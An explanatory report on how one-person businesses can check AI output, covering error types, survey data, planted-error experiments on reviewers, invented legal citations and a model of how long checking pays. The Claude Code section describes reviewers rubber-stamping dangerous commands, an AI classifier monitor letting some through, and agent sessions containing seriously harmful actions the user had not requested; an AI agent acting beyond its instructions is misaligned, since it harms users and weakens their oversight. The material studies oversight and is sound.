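# Minimal human oversight of AI in one-person and very small organisations

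## What does overseeing AI mean when one person does everything?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people watch what an AI system does while it is in use and step in when it goes wrong. Large organisations assign this job to particular staff, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for certain high-risk systems. A sole trader, who runs a business alone, has no staff to do it. If she lets an AI write to her customers or keep her books, she is usually the only person who can catch its mistakes, and she may lack both the time to look for them and the knowledge to recognise them. The term "sole trader" here also covers a charity, club or small company in which one person does nearly all the work, since it is in much the same position.

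On an Oxford Internet Institute podcast in February 2026, Johann Laux, who studies human oversight at Oxford, gave a common definition of oversight, in which people monitor an automated system during its "runtime" and can intervene. A slightly wider definition is more useful for a one-person business. Oversight is anything a person does, or arranges to have done, to notice and correct an AI system's errors before or soon after they cause harm. This also covers using a spreadsheet to check a column's total, having an accountant go through the books in January, and making a phone call to correct a wrong price before the customer accepts it.

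In an invented but ordinary case, a self-employed heating engineer spends her days fitting and servicing boilers in customers' houses. Her AI drafts 20 quotes a week from her site notes, answers customer emails, and sorts her receipts into expense categories for her tax return. She does any checking in the van between jobs or in the evening.

### What oversight usually assumes

The usual picture of AI oversight includes a reviewer who is separate from the user, has time, knows the subject and can say no. In Laux's example, a trained radiologist or oncologist checks the recommendations of an AI system that looks for cancer in lung scans. That specialist has working hours for looking at scans and can overrule the system. Some institutions add more layers. Ali Shah of the consultancy Accenture explained on the same podcast that banks are adapting their "three lines of defence" to AI. One group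 of staff uses a model, a risk department checks how they use it, and internal auditors check both.

The heating engineer has nobody above her and can reject a draft without explaining herself, which is more than many employees can do. She also takes all the blame. Laux borrowed Madeleine Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for the worker who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, and in a one-person business the customer has nobody else to blame. The engineer lacks everything else on the list. It helps to consider the three shortages separately, because a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

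The most obvious shortage is time. Reading each quote carefully for six minutes takes her two hours a week, not counting emails and receipts, and no customer pays for that time. It is also harder for her to reject a draft, because she would then have to write the quote herself at nine in the evening.

She lacks expertise in some areas but not others. She will see at once that the boiler in a quote is too small for a house with three showers, and she is probably a better judge of that than anyone a large firm would assign to the task. But she may know little more about tax than the AI has told her. Knowing how AI tools tend to fail is another kind of expertise. Maxine Setiawan, also of Accenture, pointed out on the podcast that people who use a tool are often so far from its developers that they may not know how to spot its errors. *Redefining Intelligence* (Russell and Quist, 2024) reports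 that in a 2023 survey of members of the UK's Federation of Small Businesses, 46% said that they or their workforce lacked the knowledge or skills to use AI successfully.

The remaining shortage is of independence, because nobody else checks the work. Suppose the engineer typed the wrong boiler model into her site notes. The AI copies it into the quote, she checks the quote against her own memory of the job, and everything agrees. More time would not help her much, and she already has the expertise. She needs a person, or at least a record, that did not start from her mistake. Dynamic Business' *A simple checklist for catching AI slop before it reaches your customers* (2026) gives small firms the standard advice to have a colleague read the draft, because whoever generated it already believes it. That advice is reasonable, but someone who works alone has no colleague to ask.

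Larger firms often lack independent review too. In interviews for *AI Adoption Research*, by the UK government's technology department (DSIT), most businesses said that a person always reviewed AI outputs, but that person was usually the one who had used the AI. Only a few had a set procedure. Unlike a one-person business, though, those firms could appoint a second reader.

### Errors, sorted by what it takes to see them

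Which shortage matters depends on the error. Some errors are visible on the page. For example, a quote might list a boiler at £1,450, labour at £640 and fittings at £185, but give the total as £2,725 instead of £2,275. Anyone who adds up the lines will find this without knowing about heating or consulting another document. The check requires only attention, and software can do much of it.

The engineer can catch other errors only by checking a source. The boiler price may be last year's, or the AI may have cited a clause that is not in the manufacturer's manual. Lawyers have submitted court filings with citations that AI invented. A false reference looks just like a real one. Opening the supplier's price list or the manual mainly takes time, but she also has to pick a source that the AI did not write.

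A third group needs an expert. Suppose the engineer buys a customer lunch and the AI files the bill as an allowable business expense. UK tax rules generally disallow the cost of entertaining customers, but the entry looks like every other line in the expense sheet, so studying it for longer wouldn't reveal the mistake. She could settle the matter by checking a source, but only if she suspected a problem. An expert would help mainly by recognising that the entry needs checking.

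Omissions are hard to notice because nothing on the page points to them. Suppose a customer writes to book a boiler service and mentions in passing that the flame has turned yellow, which can be a sign of carbon monoxide. The AI politely offers a date in three weeks. Every sentence in the reply is correct, but it doesn't warn the customer to turn the boiler off. The engineer has the expertise to recognise the danger, but she will notice the missing warning only if she reads the customer's email as well as the reply, or keeps a list of things no reply may leave out.

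Finally, an agent, meaning an AI that acts as well as writes, can take harmful actions. If the email tool can send its own replies, it may grant a discount, accept a booking for a week when she is away, or send one customer's quote to another. Any of these might be obvious to her at a glance. She can correct a wrong price in a draft, but once the email is sent, the customer may already have accepted the offer. Laux described the human in such set-ups as "on the loop" instead of in it, supervising a process that no longer waits for approval. As well as noticing the error, the owner needs a way to stop the action beforehand or undo it afterwards.

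### Four measures

Suppose that over eight weeks the AI drafts 160 quotes for the heating engineer, and 16 of them contain a mistake that matters, such as a price £200 too low but not a clumsy phrase. The error rate is the share of outputs of a given kind that contain such a mistake, which here is 10%. This figure applies only to quotes, and the rate for emails or expenses could be quite different.

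She reads all 160 and notices the mistake in 12 of the 16. Her catch rate is 75%: of the outputs that contain an error, the share in which the reviewer notices it. The other four quotes go out to customers. Those are escaped errors, which pass every check and reach a customer, a court, a tax office or the accounts. The arithmetic is short:

escaped errors = outputs × error rate × (1 − catch rate) = 160 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 4

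She also stops at a price that looks too high, rings the merchant, and learns that the price has gone up and the quote was right. This is a false alarm, a correct output that a reviewer flags as wrong. It took ten minutes of her time and did no other harm, but a reviewer who raises many false alarms will soon find reasons to stop checking.

In practice the engineer does not know most of these numbers. She knows about the 12 mistakes she caught. Of the four she missed, she will hear about the ones that annoyed a customer, but a customer she undercharged may accept the quote. So she will tend to overestimate her catch rate. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and discount evidence against it, can lower the true rate without her noticing.

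### How many very small businesses use AI

Many surveys of AI in business leave out the smallest firms, so it matters which businesses each figure covers. The *UK Business Data Survey 2026* comes closest to isolating sole traders because it counts them as a separate class, though that class may include a few firms with several owners and no employees. DSIT surveyed 4,450 businesses for it between October 2025 and January 2026. Of the sole traders who handle digital data, 40% used AI. Since 83% of sole traders handle such data, that is about a third of all sole traders.

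Other counts range from under 20% to nearly 40%. In June 2026 the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) put AI use at 28% of businesses with fewer than ten employees; its headline figure of 35% excludes those businesses. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that less than 20% of American firms with four or fewer employees said they used AI, though the survey asked only about the previous two weeks. As Poleg notes in *AI adoption by firm size*, the survey also covers only businesses that employ someone, so it would miss an American heating engineer who works alone. The San Francisco Fed's *AI Adoption Among Small Businesses* (2026) includes owner-only firms but pools them with firms of up to 499 staff. Nearly 40% of that combined group were using AI or planning to in 2024.

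The insurer Simply Business' *AI use among UK small businesses more than doubles in a year* gives the highest figure, 47% for the summer of 2026, up from 22% in 2025. The survey covered 1,842 UK small business owners, including tradespeople and sole traders. It mixes them with larger companies and is not an official statistic, so the one-third figure is the safer guide. The heating engineer is still somewhat ahead of her trade. Official industry codes place heating installers in construction, where the ONS found 13% of businesses using AI, the low end of its range.

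Her uses are fairly typical, at least for writing. Of the AI users Simply Business surveyed, 63% used AI to create content and 46% to save time on administration. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, lists writing, document analysis and information search as the leading tasks for generative AI in US firms of all sizes. In the *UK Business Data Survey 2026*, 28% of sole traders with digital data used AI to research information, and only 4% had a customer service chatbot. Only 5% of the sole traders who used AI had tools that make decisions with no human involvement. On these figures, most of what a sole trader has to oversee is text and answers that she could in principle read before acting on them.

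### How often anyone checks

Official British figures on checking come from DSIT's earlier survey, conducted between February and May 2025, which covered only businesses with at least five employees. Of the 700 that used AI, 67% reported "significant input or checking" of its outputs, 17% some, 10% a little and 2% none. Firms with five to nine employees reported slightly more than average. These figures may overstate how much checking happens. The question combined human input with checking, so a firm whose staff write careful instructions but barely read the result could fairly answer "significant". DSIT also interviewed the person responsible for technology, who was often describing what other people did.

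Surveys that ask narrower questions get less reassuring answers. In Australia, about half of the small and medium-sized businesses that use AI check its outputs before they affect customers, according to Leaver's *AI adoption insights* (2026), which reports on a government-commissioned survey of at least 400 owners and decision-makers a month. No other safeguard was more common. Dynamic Business reported in November 2026 on a YouGov poll for the design software company Figma, in which 28% of senior decision-makers at Australian organisations with 20 or more staff said their organisation shares AI-generated work without checking it first.

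None of this evidence covers sole traders, and it is hard to say whether they would check AI output more or less than employees do. An owner bears the losses from her own mistakes, and an employee may not feel that motive to check. But the owner also has less time, and no manager asks whether she checked.

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports a small online survey of individuals, made up mostly of open questions. It covered large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the plausible falsehoods they sometimes produce. Of the 187 participants who used such models, 38% said they always verify the information, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they never do. The researchers recruited participants through their university, LinkedIn and email. Most lived in Germany or Switzerland, and about a quarter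 of the full sample were students. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about tradespeople.

The participants' explanations carry over better. Some who claimed to verify everything also admitted that they accept AI summaries uncritically, so even an answer of "always" is not fully reliable. Among the selective checkers, one verified answers only if they "seem wrong or unclear to me". With that rule, the heating engineer would probably catch the total that does not add up. She would overlook last year's boiler price, the customer's lunch and the missing warning about the yellow flame, since none of them looks wrong. Another participant had a more demanding rule, which was to verify more readily the more harm a wrong answer could do and the less they knew to judge it by. The engineer would then at least look up the tax rules on the lunch, provided she realised that she did not know them.

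## How often do people approve AI errors without noticing?

Surveys can record how often people say they check AI output, but not whether the checking works. A reviewer may read a draft and miss an error or, worse, rubber-stamp the draft, approving it without proper scrutiny. Researchers measure how many errors get past reviewers by planting a known mistake and counting the people who notice it. None of the experiments below included sole traders. The reviewers were software testers, doctors and people with teaching experience. The evidence from everyday work comes mostly from lawyers and from people who represent themselves in court.

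### Approving commands one at a time

The largest of these experiments concerns Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software and runs commands on its user's computer. In manual mode, it shows the user each command and waits for approval before running it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a practice environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the command shown in one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

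Only 143 of the testers refused the dangerous command, a catch rate of 13.6%. With this many people, chance alone would move the figure by only about two percentage points either way. Testers who saw the command early in a session caught it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so the decline compares different people rather than tracking the same people as they tired. Anthropic does not report how it chose when to make the swap. If the testers who clicked fastest were also the most likely to reach 50 prompts, some of the decline reflects differences between the testers.

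Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, in which an AI classifier reviews each action in the user's place. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Of the 116 it allowed, the testers had caught six, so 110 dangerous commands would have passed both checks. A classifier that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones but be useless, so a full comparison also needs false-alarm rates, which Anthropic does not give for either the testers or the classifier in this experiment.

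In records of ordinary use, Claude Code's users approve 97% of the prompts that ask about a single command but reject 39% of the agent's plans for a whole task. One plausible explanation is that people think about a plan, which arrives at a natural moment for a decision, and click through the prompts that interrupt them afterwards. The percentages can't prove this, because they don't measure how many errors users catch. If 99 commands in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them. A user may also reject a safe plan because she wants the work done another way.

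Users' settings are better evidence that the permission prompts wear people down. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

There are two good reasons not to apply the 13.6% figure to a business owner. First, the testers were not working on their own projects, and they may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a practice environment could hurt them. An owner whose customer records are at stake might check more carefully. Second, Anthropic sells Claude Code, gains when customers let it run for longer, and published the experiment to justify a change to the product. Anthropic also reports some evidence from real work. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained a seriously harmful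 action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But the company did not randomly assign users to the two modes, and an AI model graded the harm.

The experiment is therefore strong evidence that people stop reading a long run of similar prompts, but it gives little indication of how many errors a particular owner would miss. Many owners may soon have fewer prompts to read, because Anthropic announced in October 2026 that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

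### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Someone approving a command has a second or two and may not know what the command does. Doctors reading an AI's diagnosis have more time and far more relevant knowledge, so they are a harder test of the idea that people defer to machines.

In a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, 44 physicians each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to evaluate their output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, which half of the physicians received unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Three doctors then scored the physicians' reasoning without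 knowing which group each physician was in. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the group with sound advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a margin of error from about 8 to 20.

That average probably understates the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's cases came with good advice. If the whole gap came from the three altered cases, the gap in those cases would be about 28 points.

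A more serious weakness of the trial is that nobody worked without AI. If the physicians would have scored 73% unaided, the flawed advice did them no harm and the sound advice helped the other group. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an earlier American trial that makes this less likely. Goh and colleagues gave half of 50 physicians access to the language model GPT-4. The median score was 76% for those with access and 74% for those without. If good advice adds so little, flawed advice presumably caused much of the difference between the groups in Pakistan, though the two trials involved different doctors, cases and models.

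Sánchez points out that every participant had received the 20 hours of training, so the trial cannot show whether they did better than untrained doctors would have. It shows only that this much training was not enough to protect them.

An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, compared 27 radiologists with different amounts of experience. They rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, making the first ten correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

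| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestion was right. Experience helped only when the suggestion was wrong, and even then the most experienced readers gave the correct rating less than half of the time. A sole trader therefore has reason to worry most about the work she knows least. A heating engineer who has priced hundreds of boilers can use that experience to judge a suggested price, but she is no better able than the beginners to notice a wrong tax category, and may be less able.

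The size of the effect is harder to generalise. No patient depended on the readings, and 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is far more than a clinic would tolerate. The result could be biased in either direction. Frequent errors might have made the radiologists more cautious, or the ten correct suggestions at the start might have led them to trust the system more than they would trust a real product.

An AI can also mislead people by leaving something out. In another small study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. They apparently took an unmarked scan as a sign that there was less to find. A polite email that omits a gas safety warning could similarly lead a reader to assume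 that no warning is needed.

People sometimes catch more errors outside the laboratory. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of automated readings of heart traces that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases and presumably corrected the rest. They did much better than the radiologists, but the errors still led to unnecessary drugs in a tenth of cases.

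### When reviewers know the AI may be wrong

Unlike the testers and the radiologists, who had no particular reason to expect a mistake, the reviewers in *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) were told to expect some. The study recruited 12 people with teaching experience to rate 12 educational videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The reviewers first scored every video on their own. They then saw an AI's scores and reasons, which they were told to verify and not copy, and rated their agreement from 1 to 5. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, each at least two points away from the original. After they discarded unclear cases, 26 planted errors remained.

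Counting an agreement mark of 1 or 2 as a catch, the experts caught 44% of the planted wrong scores. They also wrongly flagged 10% of the correct scores. They caught 29% of the planted scores that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. If the heating engineer caught 44% of her 16 faulty quotes, she would let through nine instead of four.

Even that figure comes from favourable conditions. Dong and colleagues kept only errors that a reviewer could verify from the video itself, without outside knowledge. For an owner, these errors are more like a wrong total than a wrong tax category. One of the videos also contained a mistake about when DNA replicates. All 12 experts had accepted its explanation as essentially correct, and one said they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

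The experts revised 21% of their ratings when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% when it was right. Leaving a rating unchanged was often the proper response, because an expert who had already given a sensible score had no reason to alter it after seeing a bad one. Only 17% of the revisions that followed planted errors moved towards the false score. This was about 11 of 312 ratings, so the errors rarely misled the experts.

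Forming their own answers before seeing the AI's scores may have protected participants from its errors. The experiment can't confirm this, because no group saw the scores first. If so, a sole trader who uses AI to avoid writing quotes herself would lack that protection.

### Studies that found little or no deference

People do not always follow an AI's advice. In the American trial of GPT-4, the model working alone scored a median of 92%, far above the physicians who could consult it. They would have done much better by copying its answers. Goh and colleagues suggested that some doctors dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, though they did not test this. A reviewer with that habit will reject some bad advice, but also a good deal of correct advice.

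A much larger trial in working hospitals did not find that specialists deferred to AI. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, studied 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two medical centres in western China. Two-thirds of the patients first talked to a chatbot, which wrote the specialist a report with a medical history, a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. The researchers then trained a classifier to tell which of the specialists' notes came from consultations with such a report, but it did hardly better than chance. They took this as strong evidence that the specialists had not simply adopted the chatbot's conclusions.

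The study by Tao and colleagues is reassuring about whether doctors copy a chatbot wholesale, but it provides little evidence about whether they catch its errors. The chatbot and the doctors disagreed openly in under 6% of cases. When a chatbot is usually right, doctors who think independently and doctors who copy it will write much the same notes, except in the few cases where it is wrong. Tao and colleagues planted no errors to test how the specialists behaved in those cases. The specialists spent an average of 15 seconds on each report, but they then saw the patient, which gave them evidence that did not come from the chatbot and that an owner who reads only the AI's draft would lack.

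The results conflict less than they seem to, because reviewers resist an AI more when they already have a view or can examine the thing itself than when they have only the AI's output. No single study tested this explanation, and the participants and tasks differ too much for an average catch rate to be meaningful.

### Why the errors get through

Automation bias can produce errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no prompt (van Zyl, 2026, *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*). The radiologists who adopted a wrong rating made errors of commission, and the screeners who overlooked an unmarked cancer made errors of omission. People can make either error without being lazy, because it is reasonable to trust a tool that has been right 50 times,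 and someone who questioned every output would save no time by using it.

The problem may not be specific to machines. In one experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether it came from an AI system or a human expert. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a review of medical education, reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify, and that non-specialists and trainees agree with wrong outputs more often. Both findings suggest that an owner is more likely to approve errors when she reviews work outside her trade.

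Habituation is a different process. When a prompt keeps appearing and approving it never causes trouble, people start to approve it automatically, without taking in the words. This would explain why Anthropic's testers did worse after 50 prompts, but it can't explain much about the physicians in Pakistan, who had only six cases and a little over 12 minutes for each. Showing fewer prompts might therefore prevent automatic approvals, but a person can still believe a wrong recommendation after giving it her full attention.

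Sole traders would probably name time pressure first as the reason they miss AI errors. According to van Zyl, broader reviews find that automation bias is more common when people must decide quickly. But none of the planted-error experiments described above varied how much time reviewers had, so they cannot show how many more errors people would catch with an extra minute.

Readers are used to treating clumsy prose as a sign of careless work, but language models write well even when they are wrong. Fluent wording plausibly makes automation bias worse, though Sánchez found no study that had tested this directly. The bias can also occur without fluent wording, since the radiologists saw only a suggested category on a scale and still followed it. More explanation doesn't reliably help. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who had seen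 a misleading answer from a model often failed to improve on their first diagnosis or did worse, and reading the model's reasoning did not correct this. The estimates are so imprecise that only their direction is informative.

The remaining cause is that people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it seldom appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target and varied how often one was present. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

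Experts also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* describes an experiment in which specialists missed 30% of cancers mixed into their normal clinical workload, but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common.

One explanation is that people demand more evidence before reporting something rare. If half of all bags held a weapon, an airport screener who saw a vague dark shape in one would report it. If only one bag in a hundred did, the shape would almost certainly be harmless, and the screener would let it go. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that as targets became rarer, people wanted stronger evidence before reporting one. Their underlying ability to tell targets from other objects did not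 reliably change. Professionals raised their standard of evidence about as much as novices did. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so selective publication may have inflated the average.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, mainly blame inattention instead. They asked 60 members of the public to search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and linked the misses to moments when people were thinking about something else. Both accounts can be true. The 10% rate is also the error rate assumed for the heating engineer's quotes, so errors do not have to be extremely rare for this problem to arise.

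The experiments used pictures, letters and shapes rather than business documents, so it is uncertain how strongly the findings apply to reading quotes. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Owners rarely get such prompt feedback, so the effect may be weaker for them than in the laboratory.

Reviewers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, but a more accurate AI can still leave far fewer errors undetected. By Wolfe's figures, if half of 1,000 items contain an error, a reviewer misses 7% of the errors, or 35. If only 1% of the items contain an error, the reviewer misses 30% of the errors, or three.

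The greater danger is particular errors that almost never occur. In a computer game about screening baggage, players looked for 78 kinds of forbidden item. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that they found 92% of the kinds that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players missed these rare items while regularly finding others. Similarly, an owner who often corrects prices in her AI's drafts may feel alert, and she is alert to wrong prices, but she could still overlook the missing warning about a yellow flame, an error that might come up once in several years.

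### Invented citations in court

Court decisions are the best public record of AI errors that people approved in real work. The errors are mostly precedents that a language model made up, in documents that someone then signed and filed. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and scholar, keeps a database of decisions in which courts dealt with such material. Park and Harrington (2026), who work for the legal software company DISCO, report in *Trend Watch* that it contained 1,174 decisions worldwide by April 2026.

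In the Stanford analysis *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn used the database to find out which American lawyers were responsible. She examined 114 cases from June 2023 to early October 2025 in which the court or opposing lawyers had found inaccuracies and suspected or showed that AI had produced them. The cases involved 129 firms and public offices, of which 65 (50.4%) were solo practices and 51 (39.5%) were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. A further 160 American cases involved people who represented themselves.

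The incident counts do not show that lawyers who work alone are more careless with AI, because they do not account for how many filings those lawyers submit. Law360's *Small Law AI Use Isn't Translating Into Revenue, Report Says* has the same problem when it describes smaller firms as the most likely to be disciplined over invented material because most of the punished or warned lawyers in the same database came from small firms. If solo practices submit half of all the court filings that lawyers prepare with AI, then half of the incidents is proportionate. If they submit a quarter, their rate is three times that of everyone else, and if they submit 60%, it is a third lower. Pfefferkorn gives no figure for their share of the profession or of its filings, but she does describe American law as a profession "dominated by small and solo practices", so a long list of solo offenders would be expected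 even if having a colleague check the work made no difference.

There is little sign that solo lawyers use AI more than other lawyers. In a survey by Clio, which sells software to law firms, 71% of solo practitioners and 75% of small firms used AI for legal work, Law360 reports. In a separate survey of lawyers at firms of every size, 70% used it at least weekly. Most of the solo practitioners and small firms in the Clio survey relied on general tools such as ChatGPT, and most had no formal AI policy.

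The record also overrepresents fabricated citations. Park and Harrington note that they appear in nearly every documented case, but this is partly because they are unusually easy to expose. An opposing lawyer has every reason to look up each cited case and can confirm within minutes, using a legal database, whether it exists. If it does not, the judge may write a decision about it, which Charlotin can then add to his list. If the AI instead overlooks the best available precedent, the opponent has no wish to point that out, the court may never notice, and the client may lose without knowing why.

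Most businesses have no opponent of this kind. Nobody is paid to look for mistakes in the heating engineer's quotes, for example. The court cases show that people sign AI errors that a few minutes of searching would have revealed, but not how often this happens, because the database omits lawyers who found the invented case in time and filings that nobody checked.

Lawyers have the expertise to recognise a bad citation but are short of time, while self-represented people are short of expertise. Park and Harrington say it is impossible to tell which group errs more often, because there are no reliable figures for total filings. By their count, the worldwide database recorded 304 incidents from self-represented people and 219 from lawyers in 2025. The 39% difference might mean only that more people without lawyers now write their filings with AI.

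The groups are also less distinct than the contrast implies. Pfefferkorn describes lawyers at small practices who struggle with heavy caseloads, illness and family obligations, which is consistent with a lack of time. But in many of her cases the lawyer also lacked knowledge that more time would not have supplied, because they had not understood that AI tools can produce inaccurate results. Conversely, a person with no legal training can sometimes find out that a case does not exist by searching for it, though they may not suspect that they need to, or may lack access to a good database. Legal training helps a great deal in judging whether a real case supports the argument.

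The heating engineer is like the busy lawyer when she reads a boiler quote, but closer to the person who represents himself when she reads her tax return.

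## How much checking is worth the owner's time?

The heating engineer knows what a mistake in a boiler quote looks like, so she mainly has to decide how long to search for one. A longer check catches more errors, but it takes time on every quote, including the nine in ten that are right. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates when the extra time stops being worthwhile. Lijo, an independent researcher who works on AI software, took the mathematics from search theory, which B. O. Koopman set out in a 1946 report for the US Navy. The formulas follow from their assumptions by ordinary calculus, but it is an open question whether those assumptions fit a real business.

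### How long to look

Lijo treats a check as a search for a single mistake, which may or may not be there. If it is, then for as long as the reviewer has not found it, she is as likely to find it in one minute as in the next. Her chance of finding it within V minutes is:

chance of finding the error = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

Here e is a constant, about 2.718, and κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error when there is one. Suppose κ is 4 minutes for a quote. Four minutes of reading would then catch 63% of errors, eight minutes 86% and twelve minutes 95%. The six minutes the engineer now spends would catch 78%, close to the 75% in the earlier example.

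Lijo measures losses in minutes too. A mistake takes R minutes to repair if the engineer finds it, and c minutes to deal with later if she doesn't. Suppose R is 6 and c is 246, just over four hours. At £50 an hour, those four hours are worth £205, about what she loses when a customer accepts a price £200 too low. Catching an error therefore saves her c − R, or 240 minutes.

The remaining quantity is the error rate, q, which is 10% for her quotes. When she starts reading, there is a one-in-ten chance that the quote contains an error and, if it does, roughly a one-in-four chance of finding it in the next minute. That minute is worth about 0.10 × 0.25 × 240, or 6 minutes. Later minutes are worth less, because she would probably have found any error by then. The best check ends when one more minute of reading would save only one minute:

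best checking time = κ × ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (c − R)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and q† is the error rate below which even the first minute of checking takes more time than it saves. For the quotes, q† is 4/240, or 1.7%, and the best check lasts about 7 minutes. If she sent every quote unread, she would lose an average of 25 minutes per quote to escaped errors. With the 7-minute check, the reading, the repairs and the remaining escaped errors together take about 12 minutes per quote.

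### Sorting tasks by what a mistake costs

Suppose the AI also writes her social media posts, which contain errors as often as the quotes do and are as hard to check. She loses only 26 minutes to a mistake in a post, because she can delete the post and apologise. That raises q† to 20%, twice the actual error rate, so no check is worth her time. The table applies the same invented figures for κ, R and q to four of her tasks.

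| Task | Cost of an escaped error (c) | Error rate above which checking pays (q†) | Best check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post that she can delete | 26 minutes | 20% | None |
| Booking reply that could cause a wasted trip | 86 minutes | 5% | 3 minutes |
| Quote that a customer may accept | 246 minutes | 1.7% | 7 minutes |
| Order for a boiler that the merchant won't take back | 806 minutes | 0.5% | 12 minutes |

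Tasks differ largely in how easily the owner can reverse a mistake. She should therefore spend her checking time on the tasks where mistakes would do the most harm and be hardest to undo. Spending limits and undo functions can reduce the checking a task needs by making its mistakes less harmful or easier to reverse.

Some errors are so harmful that even a very reliable AI needs checking. Suppose the AI forgets a gas safety warning in one of every 5,000 replies about boiler faults. With κ at 4 minutes, checking those replies is worthwhile if a missing warning does more harm than losing about 20,000 minutes, or 333 hours, of work. Any reasonable figure for a death from carbon monoxide would be far higher, though nobody can sensibly express a death in working hours.

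### Trusting the tool too much

The engineer has to decide how long to check each quote based on her estimate of the AI's error rate, which may be wrong. Suppose she thinks 3.3% of quotes contain errors when 10% do. She will check each quote for about 3 minutes instead of 7, and over eight weeks and 160 quotes, an average of 8 errors will escape instead of 2.7.

Her working day will seem to go better because she saves about 12 hours over the eight weeks, including the time she no longer spends on repairs, but she will eventually lose about 22 hours to the extra errors. In Lijo's formula, someone who overrates the tool by a factor of m loses κ × (m − 1 − ln m) minutes per task, which here is 3.6 minutes per quote.

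The opposite mistake wastes less time. If she thought the AI three times less reliable than it is, she would check for too long, but the net loss would be only 1.7 minutes per quote. An owner who is unsure how reliable her tool is should therefore lean towards underestimating it.

Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) reports that in experiments by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, people who trusted AI more were substantially more likely to follow its incorrect advice. Trust may depend too much on recent experience. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (Viana, Erickson and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 36 graduate student workers to describe a cycle in which people take precautions after a failure, then justify the remaining risk, for instance by pointing to the time they save, until the next failure. An owner who behaved this way would check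 hardest just after a bad quote, even if the error rate had not changed.

### Better tools and easier checks

Under Lijo's assumptions, a more accurate AI at first saves the owner time but doesn't reduce the number of errors that reach customers. As the drafts improve, a careful owner has less reason to read them closely, and her shorter checks miss a larger share of the errors, which exactly offsets the drop in errors. The number reaching customers falls only when the AI becomes so reliable that she should stop checking altogether.

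| Error rate of the AI's quotes | Best check per quote | Catch rate | Escaped errors per 160 quotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.2 minutes | 83% | 2.7 |
| 5% | 4.4 minutes | 67% | 2.7 |
| 2% | 0.7 minutes | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1% | None | 0% | 1.6 |

Lijo has not tested this prediction on people. If it is right, the catch rate can fall without the owner being careless, since the owner in the table uses her time well in every row.

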